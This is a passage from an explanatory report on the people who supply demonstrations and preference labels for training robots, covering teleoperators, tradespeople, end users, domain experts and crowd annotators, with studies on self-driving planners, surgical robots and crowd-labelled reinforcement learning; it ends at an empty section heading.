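Pilots check much of their own work. Flores deletes the recording when he spills, and he told the Los Angeles Times that more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds make a recording bad data. Deleting failures is sensible if the buyer wants a robot to copy the recordings, but it also discards material for preference labels, since a spilled pour and a clean one would be easy to compare and informative as a pair. Torne and colleagues trained their policies on good and bad attempts together, which they could not have done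 with a dataset cleaned this way.

More than 40 state-funded robot training centres had opened in China by January 2026, about two dozen of them fully operational, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), which summarises a Rest of World investigation. The workers include students, such as a 20-year-old part-timer studying computer science who described the job as fine but a bit boring.

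A centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers, whose average age is just over 20, and produces more than 20,000 pieces of usable data a day, according to Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). The recordings are then reviewed, cleaned and annotated before training. An earlier report by the same state news agency, *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (2026), describes a 23-year-old trainer in the city who gets about three and a half hours of usable data from an eight-hour day and spends the rest correcting movements and repeating trials. If his day is typical of the 40, each trainer produces about 500 pieces in three and a half hours, or one every 25 seconds. A "piece" is therefore probably a single short movement, such as a grasp, rather than a whole chore.

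Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, attributes such low yields partly to clumsy control, because operators often can't feel the object the robot is holding. As he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful.

Remote operators can work far from the robots they control. Tutor Intelligence has 100 robots in Watertown, Massachusetts. Only ten of its remote operators are in nearby Boston, and the others work from Mexico and the Philippines.

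Teleoperators also supply interventions. At Physical Intelligence, a company that builds control software for many kinds of robots, an expert teleoperator shows the robot how to fix a mistake or do better. The company says on its website that when its models fail while robots are packing orders in customers' warehouses, people step in, and each rescue also produces new training data.

### Practitioners of a trade

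Companies have begun to recruit people for their job skills. micro1's *Turn your trade skills into AI training data* invites people to record electrical installations, plumbing, carpentry and vehicle maintenance on real job sites with a wearable camera or a phone. Applicants take an AI-led interview, and the company pays for approved recordings. The steps it lists for joining do not include showing a licence or trade certificate.

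In the Chinese province of Guangdong, two data suppliers told Rest of World that they were working with dozens of electronics and packaging factories whose workers wear head cameras and wrist sensors on the assembly line. Some factory owners are reluctant because the equipment may slow workers down. One supplier tries to persuade them by saying that the trained robots will one day work in their factories. JD.com's project has also recruited staff at an elderly care centre and workers on a kiwifruit farm.

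All these people are skilled in the task, so they are domain experts in the sense that matters for robot feedback, but the companies buy recordings of their movements rather than their judgements. A plumber's video of replacing a valve shows one good way to do it, but doesn't include the plumber's opinion of two robots' attempts at the same job, or explain why one of the joints will leak in a month. Lin and colleagues collected that kind of judgement by having an expert rate peeled vegetables, but on a tiny scale compared with the trade in video.

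### End users

The people a robot serves can provide a place to record data, or they can provide judgements. Daniel Wang, who lives in Beijing, mainly provided a place. He paid 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour visit from a humanoid robot made by X Square Robot. The robot's main task was to collect data from a real home. It took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing, while a human housekeeper did most of the chores.

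Researchers ask users for judgements more directly. In Stanford ILIAD's *Drink Delivery Experiment*, participants train a robot called Fetch according to their own preferences. They watch two trajectories and move a slider to show how much better one is than the other, leaving it in the middle if they are indifferent. The instructions tell them not to use the slider to express uncertainty. They also note that customers often want fast service but may feel safer around a slow robot, and leave each participant to weigh the two. There is no answer key because the study is about what each participant wants.

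### Who labels preferences for robot companies

People outside the companies know little about who supplies the data. The 2026 reporting on the trade gives employers, wages, cities and even the names of individual pilots, but it does not identify any group of people who compare trajectories for a robot company. Most of the customers are secret too. Memories.ai told Shao that it supplies three of the top five AI laboratories but declined to name them, citing non-disclosure agreements. Encord named Toyota Research Institute and the laundry-robot maker Weave as customers but said it couldn't name most of the others.

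The best public evidence of commercial judging is in job advertisements. OpenTrain AI's *Robotics Evaluation Specialist (Remote Video)* (2026) describes part-time work for Micro1 at $15 to $20 an hour. The contractor performs simple physical actions on camera, observes how a robotic system responds, and provides a rating and structured written feedback rather than a preference label. Applicants need experience with robotics projects, but the advertisement does not name the company whose robot they will judge. The pay is well below the $30 to $55 offered for steering a robot, although part of that gap must be because the evaluation job is open worldwide, while the teleoperators have to be in the United States.

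Companies may have little preference labelling to disclose. In the method Physical Intelligence describes, the robot learns from the expert's corrections and from the overall outcome of each attempt, neither of which requires anyone to compare two clips. In the 2026 talk *Beyond Human Feedback*, Zhang described robotics as still relying heavily on hand-designed rewards or costly human annotation, and proposed using AI models to make the comparisons instead. But companies publish only part of what they do, so a firm could employ many people to compare clips without outsiders knowing.

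### Four meanings of "expert"

One of the advertised jobs requires experience with robots, another requires a driver's licence, and a third requires a background in labelling. Each could count as expertise, but the word also has a fourth meaning, which no employer can advertise for in the usual way.

In a hypothetical example, four people compare two recordings of a robot arm feeding a man who cannot lift his hands. In the first, the arm brings a full spoonful of yoghurt straight to his mouth in four seconds. In the second, it brings half a spoonful, stops short of his lips until he leans forward, and drips a little on the table.

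A therapist who helps people eat is skilled at the task. She prefers the second recording because a large spoonful that arrives too early could make the person being fed choke.

A robotics engineer recognises the pause as a fault in which the program lost track of the man's face and stalled. The engineer expects it to stall at a worse moment next time, so he prefers the first.

A labeller trained in the rules also prefers the first, because her codebook counts spilled food as a failure and does not mention pauses. She may know nothing about swallowing or face tracking, but she will apply the same standard to the next 500 pairs.

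The man being fed has standing, meaning the right to say how the robot should behave, because he lives with it. He eats with his family and likes to talk between spoonfuls, so he wants the robot to pause and doesn't care if the spoon drips.

The vote is tied two to two, and nobody misread the videos. A preference label records only which clip a person chose. It omits that the therapist and the man chose the same clip for unrelated reasons, and that the engineer would no longer object if someone fixed the face tracking.

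The four judgements also need different checks. Researchers can test the therapist's judgement against how often people cough or choke, and the engineer's against what the robot does the next day. They can test the labeller's against calibration clips, but this only checks whether she follows the rules, not whether the rules are good. The man can be wrong about how large a spoonful he can swallow safely, but it is much harder to see how he could be wrong about wanting to talk over dinner.

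In practice these meanings of "expert" overlap. The expert teleoperator at Physical Intelligence combines skill in the task with experience of a particular robot, and someone who has used a feeding robot for years may know its faults better than a visiting engineer. Sometimes the word means very little. *R2S-Eval* begins its instructions by telling annotators they are experts in comparing robot performance, then lists control of force among the things to judge from video.

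The four kinds of expertise also differ in how easily a company can obtain them. *RoboGaze* taught its labelling rules in four hours, and a company can hire engineers and therapists. It cannot teach or hire standing, which belongs to whoever has to live with the robot. If a company sells feeding robots to a thousand people, each of them has standing, but only over their own meals.

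## The case for domain experts

A therapist can see a choking risk in a spoonful that looks quick and tidy to everyone else. The argument for having domain experts judge robots generalises from cases like this one, and it has four premises:

1. People without training in a physical task cannot see some of the qualities that matter in it.
2. They therefore judge by what they can see, such as speed or smoothness.
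3. The reward model learns this substitute, and the policy trains to maximise it.
4. The resulting errors can injure people or damage goods.

If all four premises are true, a large and expensive set of labels could still teach a robot to perform dangerous actions smoothly. But the conclusion that a company should hire experts to do the labelling also depends on the assumption that lay annotators can't learn what to look for. The most detailed evidence bears more on this assumption than on the four premises.

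In this section, "expert" means only someone skilled in the task the robot performs. Several studies that seem to be about such experts are about robotics researchers or trained labellers instead.

### What a trained eye sees

Some qualities, such as contact force, don't appear in video at all, and even an expert can't recover them. A professional warehouse packer watching the can clips from FARPLS would have had little more information to judge by than anyone else.

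The argument for experts applies when the evidence is on the screen but only a trained person recognises it. In gallbladder removal, for example, the surgeon clips and then cuts the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone must first clear away tissue until both tubes are plainly visible, a state surgeons call the critical view of safety. A layperson comparing two videos has no obvious reason to mark down a robot that starts clipping too early, and might prefer it for finishing sooner.

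The premise is easy to believe, but an example is not a measurement. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from self-driving cars.

### Five annotators and 151 driving scenes

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, introduce FluidTest, a method for finding dangerous choices by a planner, the part of a self-driving system that decides the car's path over the next few seconds. They took their scenes from WOD-E2E, a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult driving situations. They kept 151 scenes after dropping those where the future was obviously uncertain, where the reference path continued at a constant speed, or where camera errors would have put the paths in the wrong place.

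For each scene, an annotator sees the front and rear camera views, can replay the previous second and can magnify any part of the picture. The page shows the planner's path alongside a reference path from the dataset, known as the expert trajectory. The annotator answers yes, no or not sure to whether the planner's path adds any danger that the reference path does not. Possible future dangers count, so the answer can be yes even if the planner's path doesn't hit anything. Labelling took about five to seven seconds a scene on average.

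Three of the five people who labelled the paths of a planner called Poutine were researchers on the project. The researchers' answers overlapped on 79.31% of scenes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7145. These figures are consistent if "overlap" means all three gave the same answer, which would happen by chance in about 28% of scenes. Both figures appear to exclude scenes that someone marked "not sure", so agreement across all 151 scenes was probably lower.

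The two annotators from outside the project were less consistent. Sun and colleagues found that these annotators had trouble picturing the car's motion from a line drawn on an image, so they could not easily foresee where that motion would lead. This seems to support the first premise, since everyone had the same images and some people inferred more from them.

But two of the three researchers had the same trouble at first. Their labels were noisier than the third's and closer to those of the outsiders, especially in ambiguous scenes. Only the third researcher knew the reasoning behind the labels and the full list of 32 threats, which the team had derived from California's driver handbook. The gap shrank substantially after the team added more worked examples to the guidance, showing how to compare the two paths, when a possible future danger deserved a "yes", and when to answer "not sure".

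The team ran out of time to give the outsiders that training. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the outsiders' lower consistency as a limitation of their study, and do not conclude that non-researchers can't label reliably. They plan to give all annotators examples, calibration rounds and consistency checks before collecting labels for their public leaderboard.

Sun and colleagues grouped the five annotators by whether they worked on the project, not by how well they drove, although the labelling page asks about driving experience. A professional driver who had not seen the worked examples might have been as inconsistent as the outsiders. The researchers' agreement shows only that they applied the same standard, and no accident data or outside judge was available to check whether that standard was right.

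The scenes on which people disagreed suggest what went wrong. In two published examples, some annotators thought the road was one-way, or wide with no oncoming traffic, so they saw no harm in the planner drifting left. In two others, the car was drifting toward traffic cones or onto a double yellow line, and some annotators either considered the drift too small to matter or missed it because they had not used the magnifier carefully. Any licensed driver in the United States should know what a double yellow line means, but the annotators who missed the drift needed to zoom in to see it.

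### The Waymo rater score

WOD-E2E includes its own human ratings, which Sun and colleagues consider unreliable. Raters gave a few possible paths in each scene a score of up to 10. A formula then gives any new path a Rater Feedback Score that depends heavily on its distance from the paths already scored, so developers can test a new planner without going back to the raters. By design, the score does not depend on the reference path, because several ways of driving through a scene may be acceptable.

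Sun and colleagues divided the planners' paths into ten bands by score and found that 40% of the paths in the top band added a threat. If the bands are equal in size, the top one contains about 15 scenes per planner, so 40% is only about six paths. That is still a poor result for a safety measure, because these are the paths it rated best.

Three of the paths with a perfect 10 show how this can happen. In the first, the reference path clearly yields to a cyclist, but neither the planner's path nor the path that the raters had scored 10 does. In the second, the reference path keeps the car still for five seconds, while the planner's path and the top-rated path both creep into a junction. In the third, the top-rated path makes a proper left turn, but the planner's path heads for the edge of the road. The planner's path still scores 10 because the formula can fail on sharp curves.

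The third case is a fault in the arithmetic that better raters would not have prevented. The first two may be mistakes by the raters, but only if the reference path is the standard, and the Waymo score was designed not to treat it as one. None of the three shows that the raters lacked driving skill or that professional drivers would have scored the paths differently.

Another of Sun and colleagues' criticisms of rater scores is weaker than it looks. They argue that a reliable measure should pick out roughly the same hard scenes whichever planner is tested. When they compared the worst tenth of scenes by rater score for two planners, Poutine and RAP, only 25% were the same. With their own threat labels, the overlap was 73%. However, the threat labels flagged about half the dataset for each planner (80 scenes for Poutine and 63 for RAP), and large sets overlap more by chance. When they compared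 the worst half of scenes by rater score, the overlap was 70%. The 73% is also a share of RAP's smaller set, and as a share of Poutine's it is 57.5%.

### From a visible substitute to a learned reward

The second premise is that people who cannot judge quality rely instead on cues such as speed and smoothness. Annotators do use these cues, but so do robotics researchers. For example, RoboArena's evaluators preferred the faster of two runs that they had scored equally.

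To support the premise, a study would have to show that lay annotators rely on these cues more than practitioners do, particularly when the cues are misleading. It could compare how the two groups choose between a smooth movement that damages tissue and a hesitant one that doesn't. FluidTest did not test this, because its annotators answered a question about danger using guidance that defined what counted as dangerous.

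The third premise is better supported because it follows from how reward models work. If annotators choose based on smoothness, the model will learn to reward smoothness, and more labels of the same kind will only make it more certain.

FluidTest shows on a small scale that a model can learn a group's standard from its labels. Two general-purpose models asked to predict the researchers' answers were right 55% and 50% of the time, which is about chance. A smaller model trained on the labels reached 83%. When the team removed scenes on which the three researchers disagreed, a model of that size got every held-out scene right, although the published figures would fit a test on as few as 14 scenes. The model learned the researchers' view of danger from their labels, and a group with a different but equally consistent view would presumably have taught it that view instead.

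A substitute measure can still be useful as long as it correlates with real quality. In the FluidTest results, average displacement error measures how far a planner's path strays from the reference path. Larger errors tend to mean more danger for any single planner, but the relationship is weaker between planners, because a small shift towards a cyclist can be worse than a large shift into an empty lane. Poutine had the lowest average error of the three planners tested, 2.44 against 2.62 for RAP, yet it added a threat in 65% of scenes, compared with 51% for RAP.

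Training a policy on a reward model creates a similar problem because the policy keeps changing. Among a robot's early, clumsy attempts, the smoother ones may well be safer, in which case an annotator who prefers them does no harm. But training then makes the robot's movements smoother and smoother, until smoothness no longer indicates safety.

### Who taught the surgical robots

One of the best-known results in robotic surgery suggests that the case for domain experts is less clear-cut, at least for demonstrations, even though surgery should be the easiest place to show that robots need them.

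In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to perform the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, none of which had appeared in the training data. The organs had been removed from the animals, and people loaded the clips and changed the tools. A high-level policy takes in camera images and outputs an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A low-level policy turns the instruction into movement.

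The robot learned its movements almost entirely from one person who was not a surgeon. Hansen and colleagues, who published the training data, report that two experienced research assistants without clinical roles recorded the demonstrations, after a surgical resident with extensive experience of the operation had trained them. One of the two recorded 17,195 of the 18,343 demonstrations, or 94%. Press accounts credit surgeons with teaching the robot. The Robot Report, a trade news site, wrote that the system learned from videos of university surgeons, and DeepLearning.AI's *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* refers to moments when "the surgeons" revised their actions.

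The same two people supplied the corrections. According to the *SRT-H* (2025) project website, the operator deliberately put the robot into a bad position, for instance by missing a grasp, and then showed how to recover. About 5,000 of the demonstrations are such recoveries. They teach the robot to recover from mistakes that the operators thought to stage. A surgeon might have thought of others, including some that non-surgeons wouldn't recognize as mistakes.

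The project drew on surgical knowledge in other ways. The team divided the phase into 17 tasks using terms from a consensus among surgeons. Before recording began, someone cleared the tissue to reach the critical view of safety. The team excluded about 10% of the organs because their anatomy was unusual, with an artery that branched or crossed the duct. The headset showed the operator a line marking where the tubes should lie and boxes marking where to hold the instruments. The research assistants therefore needed manual precision but made few of the decisions that surgeons spend years learning to make. Manual precision might not be enough if an artery were in an unusual place.

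*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* compared the finished robot with a surgeon, but nobody compared the assistants' demonstrations with a surgeon's. The robot moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly than the surgeon but was nearly 41% slower. These measurements are useful, but a layperson could also judge all three from a video. The robot's true success rate may also be lower than the reported 100%, because a robot that succeeded only 70% of the time would still complete eight operations in a row about 6% of the time.

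A second study used a robot as the surgeon's assistant. In open surgery, the assistant grasps the loose thread after every stitch and pulls it taut so that it doesn't tangle or slacken. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, recorded 160 demonstrations of this task on a silicone pad. One person controlled the robot throughout, to keep the style of movement consistent, while another sewed. The paper describes the robot's operator only as a single teleoperator. One of the two lead authors works in a hospital surgery department, so the operator may have been a surgeon, but either way there was no second operator for comparison.

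In controlled trials, where the person holding the thread could not help, the best of four policies grasped the thread 15 times out of 20. In the final test, that policy worked alongside a surgeon for five rounds of five stitches and followed the thread successfully in 23 of the 25. The surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do for human assistants, and an attempt failed only if the robot interrupted the work. In both failures, the surgeon had to let go of an instrument and correct the robot by hand.

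This result supports using domain experts as judges because the surgeon knew which errors did not matter, a reason the four premises leave out. A lay annotator with a rule about touching the thread precisely would have marked some attempts as failures even though they were good enough in practice. A policy trained on those labels might have become slower and more careful for no benefit. However, the result comes from only one surgeon and a piece of silicone.

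In research that trains robots on human demonstrations, an "expert" is often just whoever gives the demonstration. In *SUFIA-BC*, Moghani, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained policies on 50 "expert demonstrations" for each of five simulated surgical tasks. A human operator recorded them with virtual reality controllers, which the researchers chose partly because people can use them without extensive training.

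*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) trained a robot for appendix removal using recordings from small sensors attached to surgeons' ordinary hand-held instruments. The surgeons did not have to operate a robot to produce the recordings. The project tests whether a sensor can replace the robot during data collection, not how the demonstrator's expertise affects what the robot learns. Running the robot still required surgical judgement, because the program meant to recognise the phase of the operation failed with the new camera and a surgeon had to choose the phase instead.

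### From a bad label to an injury

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, warn that a policy could tear tissue or damage a vital organ in a situation outside its training data. But a bad label has to pass through several stages before it can hurt anyone, and engineers can add safeguards at any of them.

Hu and colleagues add it at the last stage, with a controller that checks each movement before the robot makes it. Someone first marks a no-go zone, for example around a major blood vessel. The controller uses a quantity b that is positive outside the zone and falls to zero at its edge, and it allows only movements for which

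rate of change of b ≥ −γ·b

where γ is a positive constant that sets how quickly the robot may approach. Suppose b is the distance to the zone in millimetres and γ is 1 per second. At 10 mm from the edge, the instrument may approach at up to 10 mm per second. At 1 mm, the limit is 1 mm per second, and at the edge the instrument cannot go any closer. If the policy requests a movement that breaks the rule, the controller substitutes the nearest one that doesn't.

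The controller relies on a learned model of how the robot moves, and that model may be wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore add a margin for the model's error and keep the robot close to positions from the demonstrations. They report that, in simulation and on a real surgical robot, the policies almost never violated the limits and still completed most of their tasks.

A controller like this works regardless of what the annotators taught the policy, but it only prevents harm that someone can describe as entering a forbidden region. A surgical clip that sits in the right place but is too loose to hold would pass every check. Avoiding errors like that depends on what the policy has learned. Defining the forbidden regions also takes surgical expertise, but far less than labelling thousands of videos would.

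### Training in place of credentials

The strongest argument against relying on experts is that a company can teach lay annotators what they need to know. FluidTest supports this argument, because worked examples brought the judgments of two inconsistent researchers close to those of the one who knew the whole system. SRT-H also supports it, because a resident taught research assistants well enough for a robot to learn from them.

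In both projects, though, somebody already knew the standard. The FluidTest team had a government handbook and a colleague who understood all 32 threats, and the research assistants had the resident. Calibration can spread one person's knowledge to many annotators, but only if someone on the project has that knowledge and can put it into examples. That is easier for a double yellow line than for the feel of tissue that is about to tear, and the guidance may never cover rare problems.

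An experiment could easily separate the effects of calibration and credentials by comparing practitioners and lay annotators, each with and without worked examples. All four groups would judge the same recordings, and the researchers would check their answers against a physical result, such as whether a sutured wound leaked. They would then train a policy on each group's labels. If lay annotators with examples did as well as practitioners, that task would not need credentials.

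A brief search found no controlled comparison of surgeons and lay people demonstrating the same robot task, though a wider search might find one. Neither FluidTest nor the surgical studies compare practitioners with lay annotators as judges. A vendor's figure for the advantage of expert labels would need to come from a controlled comparison. Otherwise, if the experts also received better instructions, the instructions might explain their higher scores.

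### Disagreement among experts, and with users

Experts also disagree with each other. The FluidTest researchers disagreed on about a fifth of the scenes, even though they worked on the same project and used the same rules. Sun and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement between annotators to driving style, which ranges from cautious to aggressive. Those differences would remain even if all the annotators were professional drivers. Surgeons needed a formal consensus in 2021 just to settle the terms for labelling videos of operations.

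Standards can also change within one team. Partway through recording the gallbladder data, Hansen and colleagues moved the retraction of the gallbladder's neck from the second task to the first, to make the robot safer and more successful. The first task therefore involves different movements in earlier and later recordings. They recommend leaving it out when analysing the workflow.

Using a single expert hides this problem without solving it. One surgeon comparing videos of suturing will produce a tidy set of labels, but some of them will reflect how that surgeon was taught to suture, and a researcher can't tell which ones without other surgeons' labels to compare.

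The expert may also want something different from the person the robot serves. In the suturing trial they were the same person, because the robot assisted the surgeon who judged it. With a feeding robot, the expert is a therapist and the person served is a man who would like to talk between spoonfuls. An annotator following the FluidTest guidance would mark down a self-driving car's path for any meaningful added risk, while a passenger might accept a little more risk to avoid sitting behind a parked van for ten minutes. A professional driver can estimate how much riskier it is to pull out around the van, but driving skill does not determine whether saving ten minutes justifies that risk to the passenger or to an oncoming cyclist, who may disagree about it.

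## What crowds and untrained people can supply

People with no background in robotics have taught robots to cross a furnished room, push an object around a table and open a simulated microwave. In 2023 and 2024, four projects tested lay feedback in detail, with from one annotator to two thousand. Any adult could judge most of the tasks, so the results provide little evidence about specialized work such as surgery. They do show that the value of lay feedback depends heavily on how the learning program uses it.

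### How HuGE uses an answer

In most preference learning, the reward both defines success and guides the robot towards it. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) separates these two jobs with Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method that uses people's answers only for guidance.

1. Researchers specify the goal as a state, such as a kitchen with a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet all open. The robot moves at random to begin with, and the program stores the states it reaches.
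2. A web page shows an annotator two stored states and asks which is closer to the goal. The annotator picks one or presses "I don't know".
3. The program trains a small network, the goal selector, on these answers. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, with closeness to the goal in place of reward, and estimates a distance f(s) for every state s.
4. The program picks a stored state for the robot to return to, called a breadcrumb. The probability of picking s is exp(−α·f(s)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all stored states. States that seem closer are more likely, and α sets how much the program trusts the estimates. At α = 0 it ignores them.
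5. The policy steers the robot to the breadcrumb. From there the robot moves at random, which takes it to new states, and the cycle repeats.

The policy learns separately, from the robot's own recordings, and the annotators' answers do not appear in its training loss. Suppose the program sent the arm to the microwave, but it ended up beside the sink. The program relabels the recording as an example of how to reach the sink, a technique known as hindsight relabelling, and trains the policy to imitate the actions. It also treats every later state in each recording as a goal in the same way. The policy gradually learns to reach any state the robot has visited, including the actual goal once the robot happens to reach it.

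### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose the robot has reached two states, one with the sliding cabinet open and one with its arm jammed in a corner. With α = 1 and estimated distances of 1 and 2, it explores from the open cabinet 73% of the time. If mistaken answers swap the two distances, that falls to 27%, and the robot needs about 2.7 times as many attempts to explore from there the same number of times. Its recordings of how it opened the cabinet are still correct. If the same answers had trained a reward model, the robot would have received more reward for jamming its arm than for opening the cabinet, and further training would have made it better at jamming it.

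Torne, Balsells and colleagues tested this in Four Rooms, a simulated floor plan that a moving point has to cross. They added random noise to the distances that a synthetic annotator used to answer the questions. At one high noise level, the goal selector favoured three places, only one of which was the goal, and the policy learned to reach all three. More noise increased the number of steps before the policy succeeded but did not lower the final success rate. The policy also reached the goal when the researchers stopped updating the goal selector partway through, although it took much longer.

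The noise in this test was random, and a mistake that all the annotators share could slow learning far more. In the example above, if α is raised to 3 and the distances are swapped, the robot explores from the open cabinet only 5% of the time, so it needs 20 times as many attempts. A simulator can run that many, but a physical robot may not be able to.

In the crowd experiment, 109 people in 13 countries answered questions about the simulated kitchen. They were unpaid acquaintances of the project's collaborators, untrained in robotics, but nearly three-quarters had a college degree, so they were not representative of the public. The researchers suggested that each person give 30 answers, which took under two minutes on average. The resulting 2,678 labels trained the robot better than synthetic labels did, possibly because the formula behind the synthetic labels was crude. They also trained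 it better than 1,670 labels from four people, but the larger group supplied 60% more labels, so the comparison cannot show that a greater variety of people helped.

MIT EECS's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, a university news story, says the 109 people also supplied the data for the tests on real robots, but according to the paper, each of those tests had a single annotator. One person gave about 130 labels while a small mobile robot with an arm spent 20 to 30 hours learning to pick up and place socks. Learning to draw the letter U took 150 labels and about six hours. Both policies started from five imperfect demonstrations.

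### Four sources of labels for one task

HuGE needs someone to reset the scene between attempts. Its successor GEAR, introduced in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023), removes most of that work by having the robot alternate between trying to reach the goal and trying to return to its starting point. Without resets, the robot may be unable to reach a promising state from where it is, so GEAR first discards states that seem unreachable based on its past recordings, then uses people's answers to choose among the rest.

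The team compared four sources of labels on the Four Rooms task:

| Who answered | People | Labels | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace | 66 | 445 | 7 |
| "Experts" from an institutional mailing list | 29 | 752 | 26 |
| An acquaintance with no knowledge of robotics or computer science | 1 | 327 | 327 |
| A person familiar with robotics and the project's algorithm | 1 | 341 | 341 |

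Balsells and colleagues report that the policy learned the task from every source and that non-expert feedback did not degrade performance. They published learning curves but no final scores, so small differences between the sources are hard to judge.

"Expert" here meant someone who knew about computer science or robotics, and the people on the mailing list had no connection with the project. The annotators only had to say which of two points on a floor plan was closer to a target room. Knowing how a robot works is little help with that, and no profession trains people to do it. The experiment is good evidence that annotators for such a task do not need a robotics background, but it did not test whether people trained in a skill such as carpentry are better than untrained people at judging a robot's performance of it.

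The researchers also screened the crowd workers. Each worker needed a marketplace qualification for reliability and answered 12 questions, including four with known answers. The researchers allowed at most one wrong answer and one "I don't know" on those four, and rejected 12 of the 78 participants. They paid $0.50 per set of questions, so the 66 accepted sets cost $33, or about 7 cents per usable label, before any marketplace fees.

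Lay workers then guided two real robots. Forty people gave 453 labels over eight hours while a wheeled robot learned to cross a room full of obstacles. Another 22 gave 200 labels in an hour while an arm learned to push an object between two corners of a table. Each robot started with about ten demonstrations and improved steadily. Software using an overhead depth camera kept the wheeled robot from hitting things, and someone nudged the object out of a corner about every half hour, so the crowd did not have to handle either problem.

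### Crowd labels against synthetic labels

HuGE and GEAR limit the influence of people's answers. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) instead used people's answers in the usual way, to train a reward model that the policy then maximised. The robot was a simulated two-legged walker that had to stand, walk or run. Through an internal platform at Apple, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

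Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The policy received 100 labels in each of ten rounds, with the last round after 190,000 training steps, and then trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels. A second set of policies learned from a synthetic annotator that always chose the clip with the higher benchmark reward. The researchers scored all the policies by that reward. In the table, a score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained directly on the benchmark reward.

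| Stage and source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last labels, crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last labels, synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last labels, crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last labels, synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The two kinds of label were therefore about equally useful until the last round, after which the synthetic labels were more useful. The crowd did better at the start, when both kinds of annotator labeled the same clips because no policy had yet received feedback. After one round of labels and brief training, the crowd's policies scored 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 on the three tasks, against 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for the synthetic annotator's. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the crowd's ties helped. When two clips both show a robot thrashing about, people often call them equal, while the synthetic annotator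 prefers whichever has a trivially higher reward.

Agreement between the two sources poorly predicted how much the policies' scores would differ. In the first round, the sources gave the same label for 75% of walking pairs but only 58% of running pairs, yet the scores differed least on running. Agreement among the people in the crowd was also misleading, because it rose from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, when the crowd's policies began to fall behind.

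Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. The rise in agreement complicates this, because people usually agree less when a judgement gets harder. The annotators may have shared an idea of good standing or walking that differed from what the benchmark rewards. The scoring favours the synthetic annotator, which had access to the reward used to grade the policies, and that reward is imperfect, as PEBBLE's one-legged walker showed. But the crowd's results were flawed too, since the policy trained on its labels for walking ran instead, lifting both feet off the ground at once.

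The researchers also trained on only the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement. The results were worse than with 100 random pairs for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), and about the same for running. The reward model may learn less from pairs that everyone finds easy. The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks.

### Examples, checks and filters

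*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of crowd labels for other researchers to reuse. About 100 paid workers from a range of professions, none with experience in robotics research, compared clips of simulated robots, driving scenes and video games. Most of the 30 tasks have 2,000 labelled pairs.

Before starting a task, workers read a description and five example judgements with the researchers' detailed explanations. The researchers mixed in clips they had already labelled and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also checked incoming labels and rewrote the task description where workers were going wrong. For left turns at a junction, they compared workers who had only the description, workers who also had the examples, and workers who had both and also had their work filtered for accuracy. Each addition raised accuracy significantly, and the full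 procedure reached 98% agreement with the researchers' own labels.

The instructions explain how lay workers could come so close. For a left turn, workers should prefer a car that reaches the finish and one that stays on the road without colliding. If these rules don't decide, they should choose the faster car, though they may answer "equal" if the average speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. A program with access to the simulator could apply most of these rules, so the 98% measures only how well workers applied the researchers' rules. Some of the rules do catch failures that a simple reward misses. For the walker, for instance, workers should mark down a robot that moves on one leg, even if it gets further.

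Policies trained on the crowd's labels reached the end of the route in 71% of driving runs, averaged over three scenarios, compared with 63% for policies trained on synthetic labels and 70% for those trained on a hand-written reward with eight components. Although the crowd's labels and the hand-written reward gave similar averages, their results differed widely by scenario. On left turns, the crowd-trained policy succeeded 70% of the time, against 53% for the hand-written reward, and in one example it waited behind a stopped car that the other policy hit. On a straight road, it succeeded 62% of the time, against 71% for the hand-written reward. Each figure comes from only three training runs.

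For the simulated robots, the choice of reward model or learning algorithm sometimes mattered more than where the labels came from. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, one set of crowd labels for a walking robot produced a score of 26 with a simple reward model and 84 with one that uses the clip's history. Synthetic labels produced scores of 86 and 80 with the same two models. With the most reliable of the three learning algorithms, crowd and synthetic labels produced almost identical average scores on walking and running tasks.

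These near-ties are weaker evidence than they look, because all the policies in the comparison learned from fixed sets of recordings, some of which contain a lot of expert behaviour. A policy trained on expert recordings can do well by imitating them, even with a poor reward. Yuan and colleagues avoided the expert recordings of Atari games for this reason, but several of their robot tasks include expert recordings.

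### Lay annotators in 2025 and 2026

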